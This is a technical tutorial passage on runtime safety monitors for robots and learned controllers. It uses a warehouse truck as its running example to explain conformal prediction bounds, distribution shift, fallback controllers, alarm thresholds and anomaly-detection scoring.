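The two slowest monitors run the policy repeatedly, so they take longer as the policy gets larger. In an earlier test with 256 proposals per step, Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds for STAC and 0.04 seconds for their own score. The truck travels 2.9 metres in 1.45 seconds, so a STAC alarm triggered 2.9 metres from the obstacle would arrive as the truck hit it.

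World models vary widely in how much computation they need. Zhang and colleagues name computing time as a main limitation of their model, especially when it runs on the robot itself or the task is fast. One remedy is to run the model only at critical moments, as *ContactGuard* (2026) does by checking a single proposed action chunk just before the robot touches something. Another is to reuse a model the robot already has. *FARM* (2026) does this by adding a small detector to a pretrained world model. The truck could run a fast image detector and the distance check continuously, and use the world model only before turns and docking.

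### General-purpose models as monitors and as authors of monitors

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can recognise mistakes that other monitors miss, such as picking up the wrong object. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, which uses STAC to catch erratic behaviour and a vision-language model to check from video whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel needs only successful runs and a description of the task. In simulation and on real mobile robots, the combination caught more than 97% of failures of kinds it had not been trained on. That figure does not account for false alarms, and it includes failures caught by STAC.

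The vision-language model in *Body and Soul* assesses progress on the current step of a task without training on the particular policy. Other developers train such models on failures. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes datasets of artificial failures made by altering successful demonstrations. This method avoids breaking equipment, but the monitor may learn to recognize the alterations better than real failures.

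Römer and colleagues object that vision-language models are slow and raise alarms only after a mistake has become visible. A model that takes two seconds to answer would be too slow for braking the truck, which travels 4 metres in that time, but it could still check whether the truck had picked up the right pallet.

The task may still fail even if the alarm comes early. *Body and Soul* cites one study in which alarms came too late or caused needless interventions, and another in which researchers predicted failures early but none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved success. *Body and Soul* also identifies recovery as the bottleneck, based on its own analysis. The truck has an easier fallback than most robots because stopping is usually safe. A robot arm that stops while holding a full cup, for example, still has to put the cup down.

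General-purpose models could also help write monitors. Zheng and colleagues propose using these models to extract requirements from documents, translate the requirements into a form that programs can check, and point out missing assumptions. Given the instruction "slow down near people", a model might produce the rule that speed must not exceed 1 m/s within three metres of a person, and add that the rule assumes the camera can see. Other tools and engineers would then check that the rule is well formed, that the truck can satisfy it, and that it agrees with recorded behaviour. If a monitor built from such rules detected a problem, a simpler, formally verified controller would take over from the learned one.

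These are proposals for a research programme, not results. The closest measured evidence comes from PIA, where a language model wrote a successful detector for one water network. This approach avoids the speed problem because the language model can take minutes to write the monitor, and engineers can test it before the machine starts moving.

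## When conditions differ from the training data

The truck's predictor and its error bound both come from recorded trips, so both can fail when new trips differ from the recorded ones, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. The predictor has learned how the truck moved in the training traces, but the truck may move differently elsewhere. The bound's guarantee holds only when the new trip comes from the same conditions as the calibration trips.

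### A dry-floor bound on a wet floor

Suppose the truck's bound of 0.2 metres came from 200 calibration trips, all on dry floors. The truck approaches a rack at 2 m/s and starts braking 2.8 metres away. On a dry floor it would stop in 2 metres, so the predictor forecasts a final gap of 0.8 metres and a robustness of 0.3. Subtracting the bound leaves 0.1, so the monitor raises no alarm. But if the floor is wet and the truck needs 2.5 metres to stop, the gap shrinks to 0.3 metres and the robustness is −0.2. The forecast is wrong by 0.5 metres, two and a half times the bound.

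The same thing would happen on nearly every wet trip of this kind, so coverage on those trips would be close to zero instead of 95%. This is hard to see in the average over all trips. With one trip in 15 on a wet floor, the bound would still hold on about 89% of all trips. In a rainy week with half the trips on wet floors, it would hold on about 48%.

Residuals give little warning. The truck moves the same way on both floors until it brakes. Its speed then falls by 0.08 m/s per record instead of 0.10. This difference of 0.02 m/s is no larger than the ordinary noise in the speed residual, and by the time the accumulated difference is obvious, the truck is already sliding towards the rack.

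Much smaller differences can also invalidate a bound. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reweighted the test data from nine standard datasets along the direction in which the inputs already varied most. Even with mild reweighting, intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time often missed that target, sometimes by a wide margin.

### How conditions change

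| Change | Example on the truck | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or site | Rain blows in at the loading door, or the truck moves to a warehouse with ramps | Suddenly, and it may reverse |
| Wear | The brake pads get thinner | Over months, in one direction |
| Other people's behaviour | Workers learn that the truck always stops, and step out later | Over weeks |
| Software update | A new steering network takes corners faster | On a known date |
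| Simulation to reality | The simulator's floor has the same grip everywhere | On the first day of service |

A monitor can also cause a shift. If the owner widens the bound, the truck brakes earlier, and the people and vehicles around it respond. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating safety margins can change behaviour enough to invalidate the guarantee behind them. Its method therefore compares the errors under the old and new margins, using the same random events for both, and allows for the difference.

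The effect of a change also depends on what the predictor can observe. If it receives a reading of how wet the floor is, rain changes only how often it receives each kind of input, which is called covariate shift. Without that reading, the same inputs now lead to a different outcome, so the relationship it learned is wrong. This is called concept shift, and reweighting the old data cannot correct it.

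### Detecting a shift

An alarm that goes off whenever the inputs look unfamiliar is a poor guide to danger, as Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, yet the pole stayed safely upright. The controller handled changes in mass but tended to do worse as gravity increased. In the truck's camera images, repainted racks might look more unfamiliar than a film of water, even though the water is more dangerous.

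Several recent methods try to detect only harmful shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) samples alternative versions of a model and measures how strongly they disagree with the original on new inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild changes in the inputs, raises an alarm for harmful ones, and distinguishes concept shift from extreme covariate shift.

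*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) concerns models for tables of data. Its detector raises an alarm only if one test shows that the inputs have changed and a second test indicates harm. While conditions are unchanged, its false alarm rate cannot exceed that of either test alone. After a shift, no absolute limit on false alarms is possible, but the second test can still only remove alarms. The paper describes harm without a visible change in the inputs as possible but rare. A wet floor is such a case for a truck that cannot sense water, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

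The truck can check most of its forecasts, because the outcome of a five-second forecast is known five seconds later. If the bound is expected to fail on 5% of trips, three failures in a row have a 1 in 8,000 chance, so at 9,000 trips a month they would occur by chance only about once a month. Three wet trips in a row would therefore suggest a problem. If the wet trips are scattered among dry ones, the failure rate rises only from 5% to 11%, and the owner would need roughly a hundred trips to be fairly sure that something is wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops this idea into a formal test that tracks a model's average error over time and limits the chance of a false alarm.

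A running average can also hide periods when the bound holds less often. If the floor is damp every morning and dry every afternoon, the bound might hold on 90% of morning trips and 100% of afternoon trips, while the average since the first day would stay near 95%. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) shows that a test with a single starting point can miss such changes, so the owner should also look at separate recent periods.

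Alarms also remove some of the evidence, because when the truck brakes in response to one, nobody learns whether it would otherwise have broken the half-metre rule. The forecasts that the owner can check directly therefore come mostly from trips that the monitor predicted would be safe.

### Reweighting the old data

If only the mix of conditions has changed, the owner can reweight the calibration traces to match the new mix. Suppose all 1,000 of the truck's traces are used for calibration, and 20 of them are from wet floors. For a week in which half the trips are wet, each wet trace would get a weight of 25 and each dry trace a weight of about 0.5. The weighted set would be only as informative as about 78 equally weighted traces, because the 20 wet traces would carry half the total weight. Reweighting cannot account for heavy loads on wet floors, because no trace includes that combination.

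*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies this kind of reweighting to STL formulas learned from labelled trajectories. The weights must be accurate, but they are hard to estimate from complicated inputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that estimates the weights after a shift alarm, without new labels. In its test, however, all calibration examples were harmless and all examples after the shift were labelled harmful. The relationship between inputs and labels may therefore have changed as well, and the paper cautions that its figures for recovered coverage depend on these choices.

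### Robust conformal prediction

Another option is to assume a limit on how far conditions can change and widen the bound in advance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the method of Lindemann and colleagues in this way, using the theory from *Robust Validation*.

The simplest measure of change is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one event. If the distance is at most ε, the probability that the error stays within a given bound can fall by at most ε. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same rule for optimisation software. To compensate, the engineers add ε to the coverage they ask for. With K calibration runs and an acceptable failure rate of δ, the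 bound becomes the pth smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

With δ at 5%, the formula gives these results.

| Assumed limit ε | Bound with 200 calibration runs | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191st smallest error | 19 |
| 0.03 | 197th smallest error | 49 |
| 0.04 | 199th smallest error | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | infinite | no number is enough |

The limit must be smaller than the failure rate, because otherwise the entire shift could consist of errors larger than any in the calibration set. For other measures of distance, a computer solves a small numerical problem to find the adjusted position.

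For the truck, wet floors account for 2% of the traces and 6.7% of the trips. The resulting distance is at most 0.047, just below 0.05. With 300 calibration traces, the bound becomes the largest error among them. This bound covers the year's average mix of trips but not a rainy day when every trip is wet.

Zhao and colleagues also improved the indirect form of the monitor. They scale the errors at each step and use the largest scaled error in each run, instead of dividing the failure rate among the future steps. The number of calibration runs needed therefore no longer grows with the prediction horizon.

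#### The experiments and the size of the limit

All their experiments used simulated data and a coverage target of 80%. The first added random noise to the altitude in one F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They estimated the distance at 0.142. The direct form, which bounds the robustness itself, reached 80% coverage only in its robust version. The indirect forms reached it without the robust correction because their bounds were already conservative.

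In the second experiment, a robot arm picked up a box, showed it to an inspector and put it down. The researchers shifted the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each direction, and estimated a distance of 0.051 for the direct form and 0.076 for the indirect forms. They left out runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) then tested swarms of five, seven and ten drones. They lowered the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9, a change of less than 2%. The estimated distances between distributions ranged from 0.077 to 0.172. For a single drone in a swarm of five, where the estimate was 0.172, the robust direct method's coverage was centred above the 80% target.

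These distances are large for such small changes. At a failure rate of 5%, each would have made the bound infinite. The method handled these shifts only because the researchers accepted a failure rate of 20%, which would be too high for most safety alarms.

The limit, ε, is also hard to know. To estimate it for the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues compared errors from 800 runs under the old conditions with errors from 800 runs under the new ones. An owner with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on them directly and would not need a robust bound. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they made the estimate to validate their method and that ε is a tuning parameter in practice. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of limit a longstanding problem.

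Physical knowledge can sometimes give a more useful limit. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, also covers the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every error to move by up to a set amount and a small share of the errors to change arbitrarily. If a wet floor adds half a metre to nearly every error, the total variation distance is close to 1 and the robust bound is infinite. But if the owner knows from braking tests that water adds at most half a metre, a bound of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres is enough.

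### Adaptive conformal prediction

Instead of guessing the limit beforehand, the monitor can adjust its bound after each mistake. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the rule

new δ = old δ + γ × (target − miss)

Here δ is the failure rate used to choose the next bound, the target is the long-run failure rate the engineers want, and γ is the step size. "Miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. A miss therefore lowers δ and widens the bound, while a success narrows it slightly.

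Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. With a target miss rate of 0.05, a success raises δ from 0.05 to 0.05025, and a miss lowers it to 0.04525. One miss lowers δ by as much as 19 successes raise it, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 1 in 20.

Suppose the truck makes one forecast per trip and the floor suddenly becomes wet. Every wet trip produces an error of half a metre, larger than any of the 200 calibration errors from dry floors. The table compares a monitor that keeps those 200 errors with one that always uses the latest 200, so that errors from wet trips gradually replace those from dry ones.

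| Misses in a row | Next δ | Position of the bound | Dry errors only | Latest 200 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 191st | too small | too small |
| 1 | 0.04525 | 192nd | too small | too small |
| 4 | 0.031 | 195th | too small | too small |
| 5 | 0.02625 | 196th | too small | 0.5 m |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 201st | infinite | not reached |

If the monitor computes its bound from the latest 200 errors, it adapts after five misses, or about 15 minutes of driving. By then, the five largest of those errors come from wet conditions, and the bound has risen to their level.

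With dry errors only, the monitor never finds a suitable bound. After the tenth miss, the position is past the end of the list, so the bound is infinite and every forecast triggers an alarm. These forecasts count as successes, so δ slowly rises until the bound is finite again and the monitor misses. It settles into a cycle of 19 infinite bounds followed by one miss. The miss rate is exactly 5%, as intended, but the bound is useless on every trip.

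#### A long-run average

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target whatever happens to the data. After T forecasts, its distance from the target is at most

(0.95 + γ) / (γ × T)

for a target and starting δ of 0.05. With γ at 0.005 and one forecast per trip, this is 2.1 percentage points after a month of 9,000 trips. After one day of 300 trips it is 64 points, so the formula guarantees almost nothing about the first day. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one.

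A long period of easy conditions can cause a monitor to miss more when conditions next change. If the dry forecasts become more accurate, a monitor with an old calibration set records few misses and raises δ. At δ = 0.3, it could miss 63 times in a row before δ fell to zero or below. The owner can prevent this by setting a maximum for δ, though this causes somewhat more false alarms.

A larger step size γ speeds up the response but makes the bound unstable. With γ = 0.05 and 200 calibration errors, a single miss lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes the next bound infinite.

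A study from another field gives an idea of how long intervals take to adapt when conditions change. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracked scores for AI software agents, including around a new release. Fixed intervals lost coverage after the release, while adaptive ones widened by 35% within six hours and took 48 hours to settle. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the fixed ones.

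#### Waiting for the outcome

If the truck makes ten forecasts a second and each covers the next five seconds, the monitor makes 50 forecasts before it can check the first. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that the rule then behaves like 50 separate rules used in turn, each updated once every five seconds. This weakens their guarantee, so the truck would need about 27 hours of driving to bring the miss rate within one percentage point of a 5% target, compared with 32 minutes if it knew each outcome immediately.

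They also simulated sudden changes in the size or average of the errors, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage usually took 100 to 200 steps to recover. Longer delays made the drop in coverage deeper but did not consistently make it last longer, perhaps because the researchers chose the best step size for each delay after seeing the results. Part of the recovery time appears to come from measuring coverage over the last 100 steps, since early misses count for that long. Even so, the truck would travel 20 metres in 100 steps of a tenth of a second each.

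Whether adapting helps depends on how long the new conditions last. In simulations where each error resembled the last, El Halabi and Brandt found that large steps worked best when the resemblance lasted much longer than the delay. When it faded before the outcomes arrived, small steps were generally better. The truck's monitor has time to learn from a rainy afternoon, but not from a patch of oil that the truck crosses in one second.

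Researchers have applied the same rule to other parts of a robot. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it with learned filters meant to keep a controller safe, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses it to allow for a world model's errors when judging whether a planned action is safe.

### The race car study

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test on cyber-physical systems, combining adaptive conformal prediction with incremental learning. Their monitor saves the stretches of driving that it predicted badly, groups those with similar movements, and trains an additional predictor for each group. In operation, it uses the predictor whose group best matches the car's recent movements.

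The original predictor was kept because retraining made it less accurate in conditions it had already learned. In one example, a retrained model predicted better on the corners of a course but worse on the straights. Choosing between the old and new models avoided this loss of accuracy.

Both case studies were simulations. In the first, a small F1Tenth race car drove around a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide, using 21 laser distance readings. The researchers removed some readings or added noise. In the second, a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track faced up to five. The monitor predicted collisions up to five steps ahead, with a target of 90% coverage.

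The table gives recall (here, of violations) followed by precision, for the hardest version of each change.

| Method | Five laser readings missing | Strong laser noise | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a bound | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
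| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive with incremental learning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The full method also gave the earliest alarms, on average 4.8 to 4.9 steps before the violation, of a possible five. Prediction without a bound averaged 2.9 steps with the missing readings and about four in the other two cases. The full method's weak point is precision, as about four in ten of its alarms were false when there were five other cars.

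The results with missing readings show that good coverage does not guarantee good recall. The ordinary bound held 88% of the time, close to the target, yet the monitor missed 44% of the violations. Most moments in a drive are easy to predict, so the errors can cluster in the few moments before a crash. The adaptive rule did not help because it responds only to how often the bound fails overall. Recall improved only after the monitor had learned from driving with the readings missing.

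That improvement therefore applies only after the monitor is retrained. When the car first loses five readings, recall would be closer to 0.56. The monitor also received the exact positions of the car, walls and other vehicles throughout. The missing readings affected only the car's controller, but on a real car they could also affect the monitor.

Given the same calibration errors, robust conformal prediction always gives a bound at least as wide as ordinary conformal prediction does, so its bound should hold at least as often. But in the undisturbed corridors, the ordinary bound held 92% of the time and the robust one only 41%. Lin and colleagues attribute the robust method's failure to shifts beyond its limit, but such shifts cannot explain why it did worse than the ordinary method. The robust method's results in the table are therefore weak evidence against it.

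Their stronger objection to the robust method is that no valid robust bound existed even before the researchers changed anything. The estimated distance between calibration and operation was 0.142 for the undisturbed corridors and 0.159 for the race track with one other car, both above the failure rate of 0.1. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because the calibration sets were small (about 61 runs for the corridors) and small samples from identical distributions can look different.

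### When the monitor learns that a fault is normal

A car that has lost five laser readings needs a repair. Incremental learning instead adapts the monitor's predictor to the damaged car, which shrinks the prediction errors that were evidence of the fault.

Slow wear is more dangerous because no single day looks unusual. Suppose the truck's stopping distance grows by 1 centimetre a day, and the owner retrains the predictor every night on the last seven days of driving. The forecasts are always about four days out of date, so they are wrong by about 4 centimetres, well within the 20-centimetre bound. After 50 days the truck needs 2.5 metres to stop, but the errors are no larger than they were in the first week.

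The retrained predictor accurately predicts how the truck now moves, which helps it predict violations, but the fallback fails. The alarm distance of 2.9 metres allowed only 2 metres for stopping. With worn brakes, the truck also uses up the half-metre margin and stops against the obstacle.

A frozen copy of the original predictor would reveal the problem, because its error would pass 20 centimetres after about 20 days while the retrained predictor stayed accurate. The owner should therefore run both and investigate when their predictions diverge. A fixed limit on the measured stopping distance, such as 2.2 metres, is simpler and does not depend on a learned model. An adaptive bound needs a similar limit, because a bound that keeps widening is a sign that something has changed.

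*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) proposes a method for two further problems, which arise with controllers that update their model of a machine's motion as it moves. First, sensors can't directly measure the part of the motion that the model learns, so the usual rule has no observed error to work with. Second, the controller plans several steps ahead, so the bound has to cover all of them. A truck that retrains overnight can avoid the first problem by checking its forecasts against measured distances.

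### Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing the monitor

Recalibration is enough when the forecasts are still useful but the size of their errors has changed. It needs at least 19 complete trips from the new conditions, and preferably about 200, none of them used for training. The truck makes about 20 wet trips a day, so it could collect 19 in one day and 200 in ten days. The trips must also be at the speed the owner wants to approve. If the truck slows to 1 m/s on wet floors as a precaution, its traces will not show how it behaves at 2 m/s, and the owner will need supervised tests at full speed on an empty wet floor.

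Retraining is better when the errors follow a pattern, such as forecasts that are always half a metre too optimistic. Recalibration would cover such errors by widening the bound, but the wider bound would cause alarms on many trips where the truck stops in time. To retrain, the owner needs new traces for training, enough old ones to prevent forgetting, and a separate set of new trips for calibration. The owner cannot reuse the old calibration errors because they came from the old predictor. Collecting 200 wet trips for training and 100 for calibration would take 15 days. A software update that changes how the truck drives requires at least a new calibration set, even if the monitor stays the same.

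A predictor trained in a simulator can be deployed on the same terms. Nineteen real trips are enough for a valid 5% bound however poor the simulator is, but a poor one will make the bound wide.

If a truck's brakes are worn, neither remedy is appropriate until they are repaired. Calibrating on the truck before then would fit the bound to the faulty brakes, and the data would be out of date after the repair.

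The owner should withdraw the monitor if it stops receiving a quantity used in the requirement, if its bound is too wide for it to approve any trip, or if the truck has entered conditions for which there are no data. There are currently no data for heavy loads on wet floors, so the truck should avoid this combination or drive slowly, with the ultrasonic distance check still running. The display must also show that the monitor is off, since workers could otherwise take a lack of warnings to mean that the truck is safe.

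## Testing a monitor and setting its alarm threshold

Whether the owner keeps, recalibrates or retrains the monitor, an alarm helps only if the truck still has room to stop, so testing starts with the stopping distance. The first calculation allowed 0.2 seconds for the monitor and brakes to react. Suppose the owner measures the time from the camera image to the brakes gripping and gets 0.5 seconds. At 2 m/s, the truck travels 1 metre before it starts to brake. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 2 seconds and 2 metres, so the truck needs 2.5 seconds and 3 metres to stop. With the half-metre margin, the alarm must come while the gap is at least 3.5 metres.

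If the truck continued at 2 m/s from that point, it would break the half-metre rule 1.5 seconds later, so 1.5 seconds is the shortest useful lead time for a fixed obstacle. After an alarm at 2.5 metres, the truck would hit the obstacle at 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s, a much milder collision, but the alarm should still count as missed in the test.

The alarm must come earlier when an obstacle is moving towards the truck. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 metres in the 2.5 seconds the truck takes to stop, so the alarm must sound when the person is still 7.25 metres away.

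### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers often organise the response to an alarm as a Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the system. The architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines.

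Zheng and colleagues point out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the main one. The truck's steering network guides it around a warehouse, while the safe controller only has to brake in a straight line, which an engineer can check by hand.

However, a fallback works only from certain states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, deal with this limit. A region of attraction is the set of states from which a controller can bring the machine back to where it should be. For the truck, the equivalent is every combination of speed and gap from which braking still works:

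gap ≥ 0.5 + 0.5v + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 2 m/s on a dry floor, the gap must be at least 3.5 metres. With a heavy load on a wet floor, where the deceleration may be only 0.5 m/s², it must be at least 5.5 metres. A single rule for all conditions has to use 5.5 metres, so the truck will sometimes stop for obstacles it could easily have avoided. Jäger and colleagues instead calculate the region for the current conditions during operation and switch among several trusted controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

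Stopping can itself be dangerous. A hard stop can topple a tall load or surprise a forklift driver behind the truck. A driverless car that halts in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an insulin pump that shuts off because of a faulty sensor can leave the patient's glucose too high. So the owner should test the fallback as carefully as the monitor.

Repeated switching is another problem. If the truck brakes at 3.5 metres and resumes at 3.51, sensor noise of 5 centimetres could make it brake and resume repeatedly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control to the main controller only when the system is safe and stable. The truck, for example, might resume only after the gap has stayed above 4.5 metres for two seconds. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes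 some information to the main controller to avoid unnecessary fallbacks.

### Alarms for rare events

The rarer a danger is, the larger the share of false alarms. Suppose the owner has improved the truck's driving so that only one five-second window in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor catches 95% of the dangerous windows in time and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In a million windows, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe windows. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general,

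share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of windows that are dangerous, d is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of safe windows that it flags.

In a day of 300 trips, the truck drives through 10,800 such windows. About one would be dangerous, and the monitor would raise about 108 false alarms, or seven per hour of driving. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous window, the share of alarms that are real would rise to only 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one safe window in 10,500.

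Satellite data show the same effect. Kotowski and colleagues report that isolation forest, a standard method, found 97% of the events on all the channels of the first European mission, but its precision was below 0.001.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this problem, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right on 99.99% of the truck's windows. Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.90 for a model that found only about 1% of the anomalies on six channels. They define accuracy as correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses. Accuracy defined this way cannot exceed recall, the share of anomalies found, so the 0.90 must come from a different formula, probably one that also counts quiet periods as correct.

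### Persistence rules and graded responses

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several warnings in a row. If the monitor needs two successive warnings and its errors are independent, it flags only 0.01% of safe windows instead of 1%. If it still detects 90% of dangers, 47% of its alarms are real. But errors tend to persist, because a patch of glare that causes an error in one window usually causes another in the next. If half the false warnings are followed by another, only 1.8% of the alarms are real. The owner should measure how often this happens on safe trips before relying on the rule.

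Waiting also reduces the lead time. If the monitor checks ten times a second and waits for five warnings in a row, the alarm comes 0.4 seconds after the first warning. The truck travels 80 centimetres in that time, so the first warning has to come at 4.3 metres instead of 3.5. The predictor must then predict further ahead, where its forecasts are usually less accurate.

A graded response reduces this extra stopping distance. The truck can brake gently at the first warning and fully only if the warnings continue. If it brakes at 0.5 m/s² for the first 0.4 seconds, it needs 38 centimetres more to stop than if it had braked fully at once, instead of 80. If it brakes fully at the first warning and releases the brakes when the warnings stop, its stopping distance doesn't increase, but the load gets more jolts.

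Brief slowdowns also make false alarms less disruptive. Slowing to 1 m/s for two seconds and speeding up again delays the truck by about 1.5 seconds, while a complete stop that a worker has to clear might delay it by 30 seconds. With 108 false alarms a day, the total delay would be about three minutes for slowdowns and 54 minutes for complete stops.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M, the truck should stop when

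probability of danger > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $5 and a collision costs $20,000, the truck should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 4,000. An alarm that is right only 0.9% of the time can therefore be worth having. For each correct alarm there are about 105 false ones, which cost $526 in total, while the correct alarm prevents $20,000 of damage.

Few monitors produce reliable probabilities, so the owner may have to count errors at several thresholds, using trips that were not used for training or calibration. The table gives hypothetical results for a million windows (about three months of driving), 100 of which are dangerous.

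| Threshold | Dangers caught in time | False alarms | Total cost at $20,000 per miss | Total cost at $2,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | $270,000 | $252,000 |
| Medium | 95 | 10,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| High | 80 | 1,000 | $405,000 | $45,000 |

The medium threshold is best if a miss means a serious collision, and the high one is best if it means a scraped rack. The calculation should also include the danger of the fallback. If one false stop in 200 topples a load and causes $20,000 of damage, the average false alarm costs $105 instead of $5. At $20,000 per miss, the medium threshold would then cost $1.15 million and the high one $505,000.

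False alarms also become more harmful as they become more frequent, because workers who hear seven an hour will start to ignore them or switch the monitor off. For this reason, Kotowski and colleagues rank avoiding false alarms first among their criteria for satellite monitors, and they use the F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight than recall. They rank the timing of detections much lower because the engineers work on the ground and usually have time to respond. The truck's owner would need to rank timing near the top.

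Setting the threshold at a high percentile of past scores, as Nguyen and colleagues did for two of their detectors, controls how often the monitor warns but does not account for the costs or the lead time.

### Point adjustment

Many published detector scores depend on a scoring rule called point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for every step of an anomaly if it flags any one of them. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that the rule is used because one alert during an anomaly may be enough for people to react in time. In the paper's worked example, point adjustment raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

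The rule makes long anomalies almost impossible to miss. A detector that fires at random on 5% of steps misses all 100 steps of an anomaly with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so it gets full credit about 99.4% of the time.

With longer anomalies, a random detector can also achieve high precision. Suppose a 10,000-step recording contains one 1,000-step anomaly, and a detector fires at random on 0.5% of steps. It flags about five steps inside the anomaly and 45 outside. Without adjustment, its F1 is 0.01. With adjustment, the five hits count as 1,000 and the F1 is 0.98. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) demonstrated the problem in theory and by experiment, and found that random scores could match the best published methods.

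Point adjustment can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues scored PIA, their water-network detector, without point adjustment, and its F1 was far above PCA's. But PCA's alarm was on for at least 17% of each of the seven attacks, so point adjustment would give PCA full credit for all of them. The reported precision and recall imply an adjusted F1 of about 0.98 for PCA and 0.95 for PIA. Each attack lasted at least 24 hours, so an operator who needs only one alert per attack might reasonably prefer PCA, but one who needs to know whether the attack is still going on would prefer PIA.

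The rule's worst feature for the truck is that it counts a detection on the last step of an anomaly as much as one on the first. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant that gives credit only for a detection within the first k steps, which is closer to what the owner needs. Another variant gives the extra credit only if the detector flags at least K% of the anomaly. Researchers still report scores under the original rule. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports one alongside an ordinary F1 and a score based on the K% variant, and acknowledges that the original rule can overestimate performance.

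### How far the replacement scores can be trusted

*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) compares ten scores on artificial examples. The table shows five of them. In the middle column, the detector's alarm starts and ends before the anomaly begins. This is an error here because the task is to mark abnormal data, not to predict them.

| Score | Perfect detection | Alarm before the anomaly | Random scores |
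|---|---|---|---|
| Point-adjusted F1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Affiliation F1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| AUC-ROC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| VUS-ROC | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| VUS-PR | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Affiliation F1 measures how close in time the alarms are to the anomalies, but it gives an alarm in the wrong place nearly the same score as a perfect one. Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR, partly because a slightly late alarm barely changes the score. This tolerance is useful for comparing detectors when the labels are imprecise, but a drawback for the truck, where half a second determines whether there is a collision.

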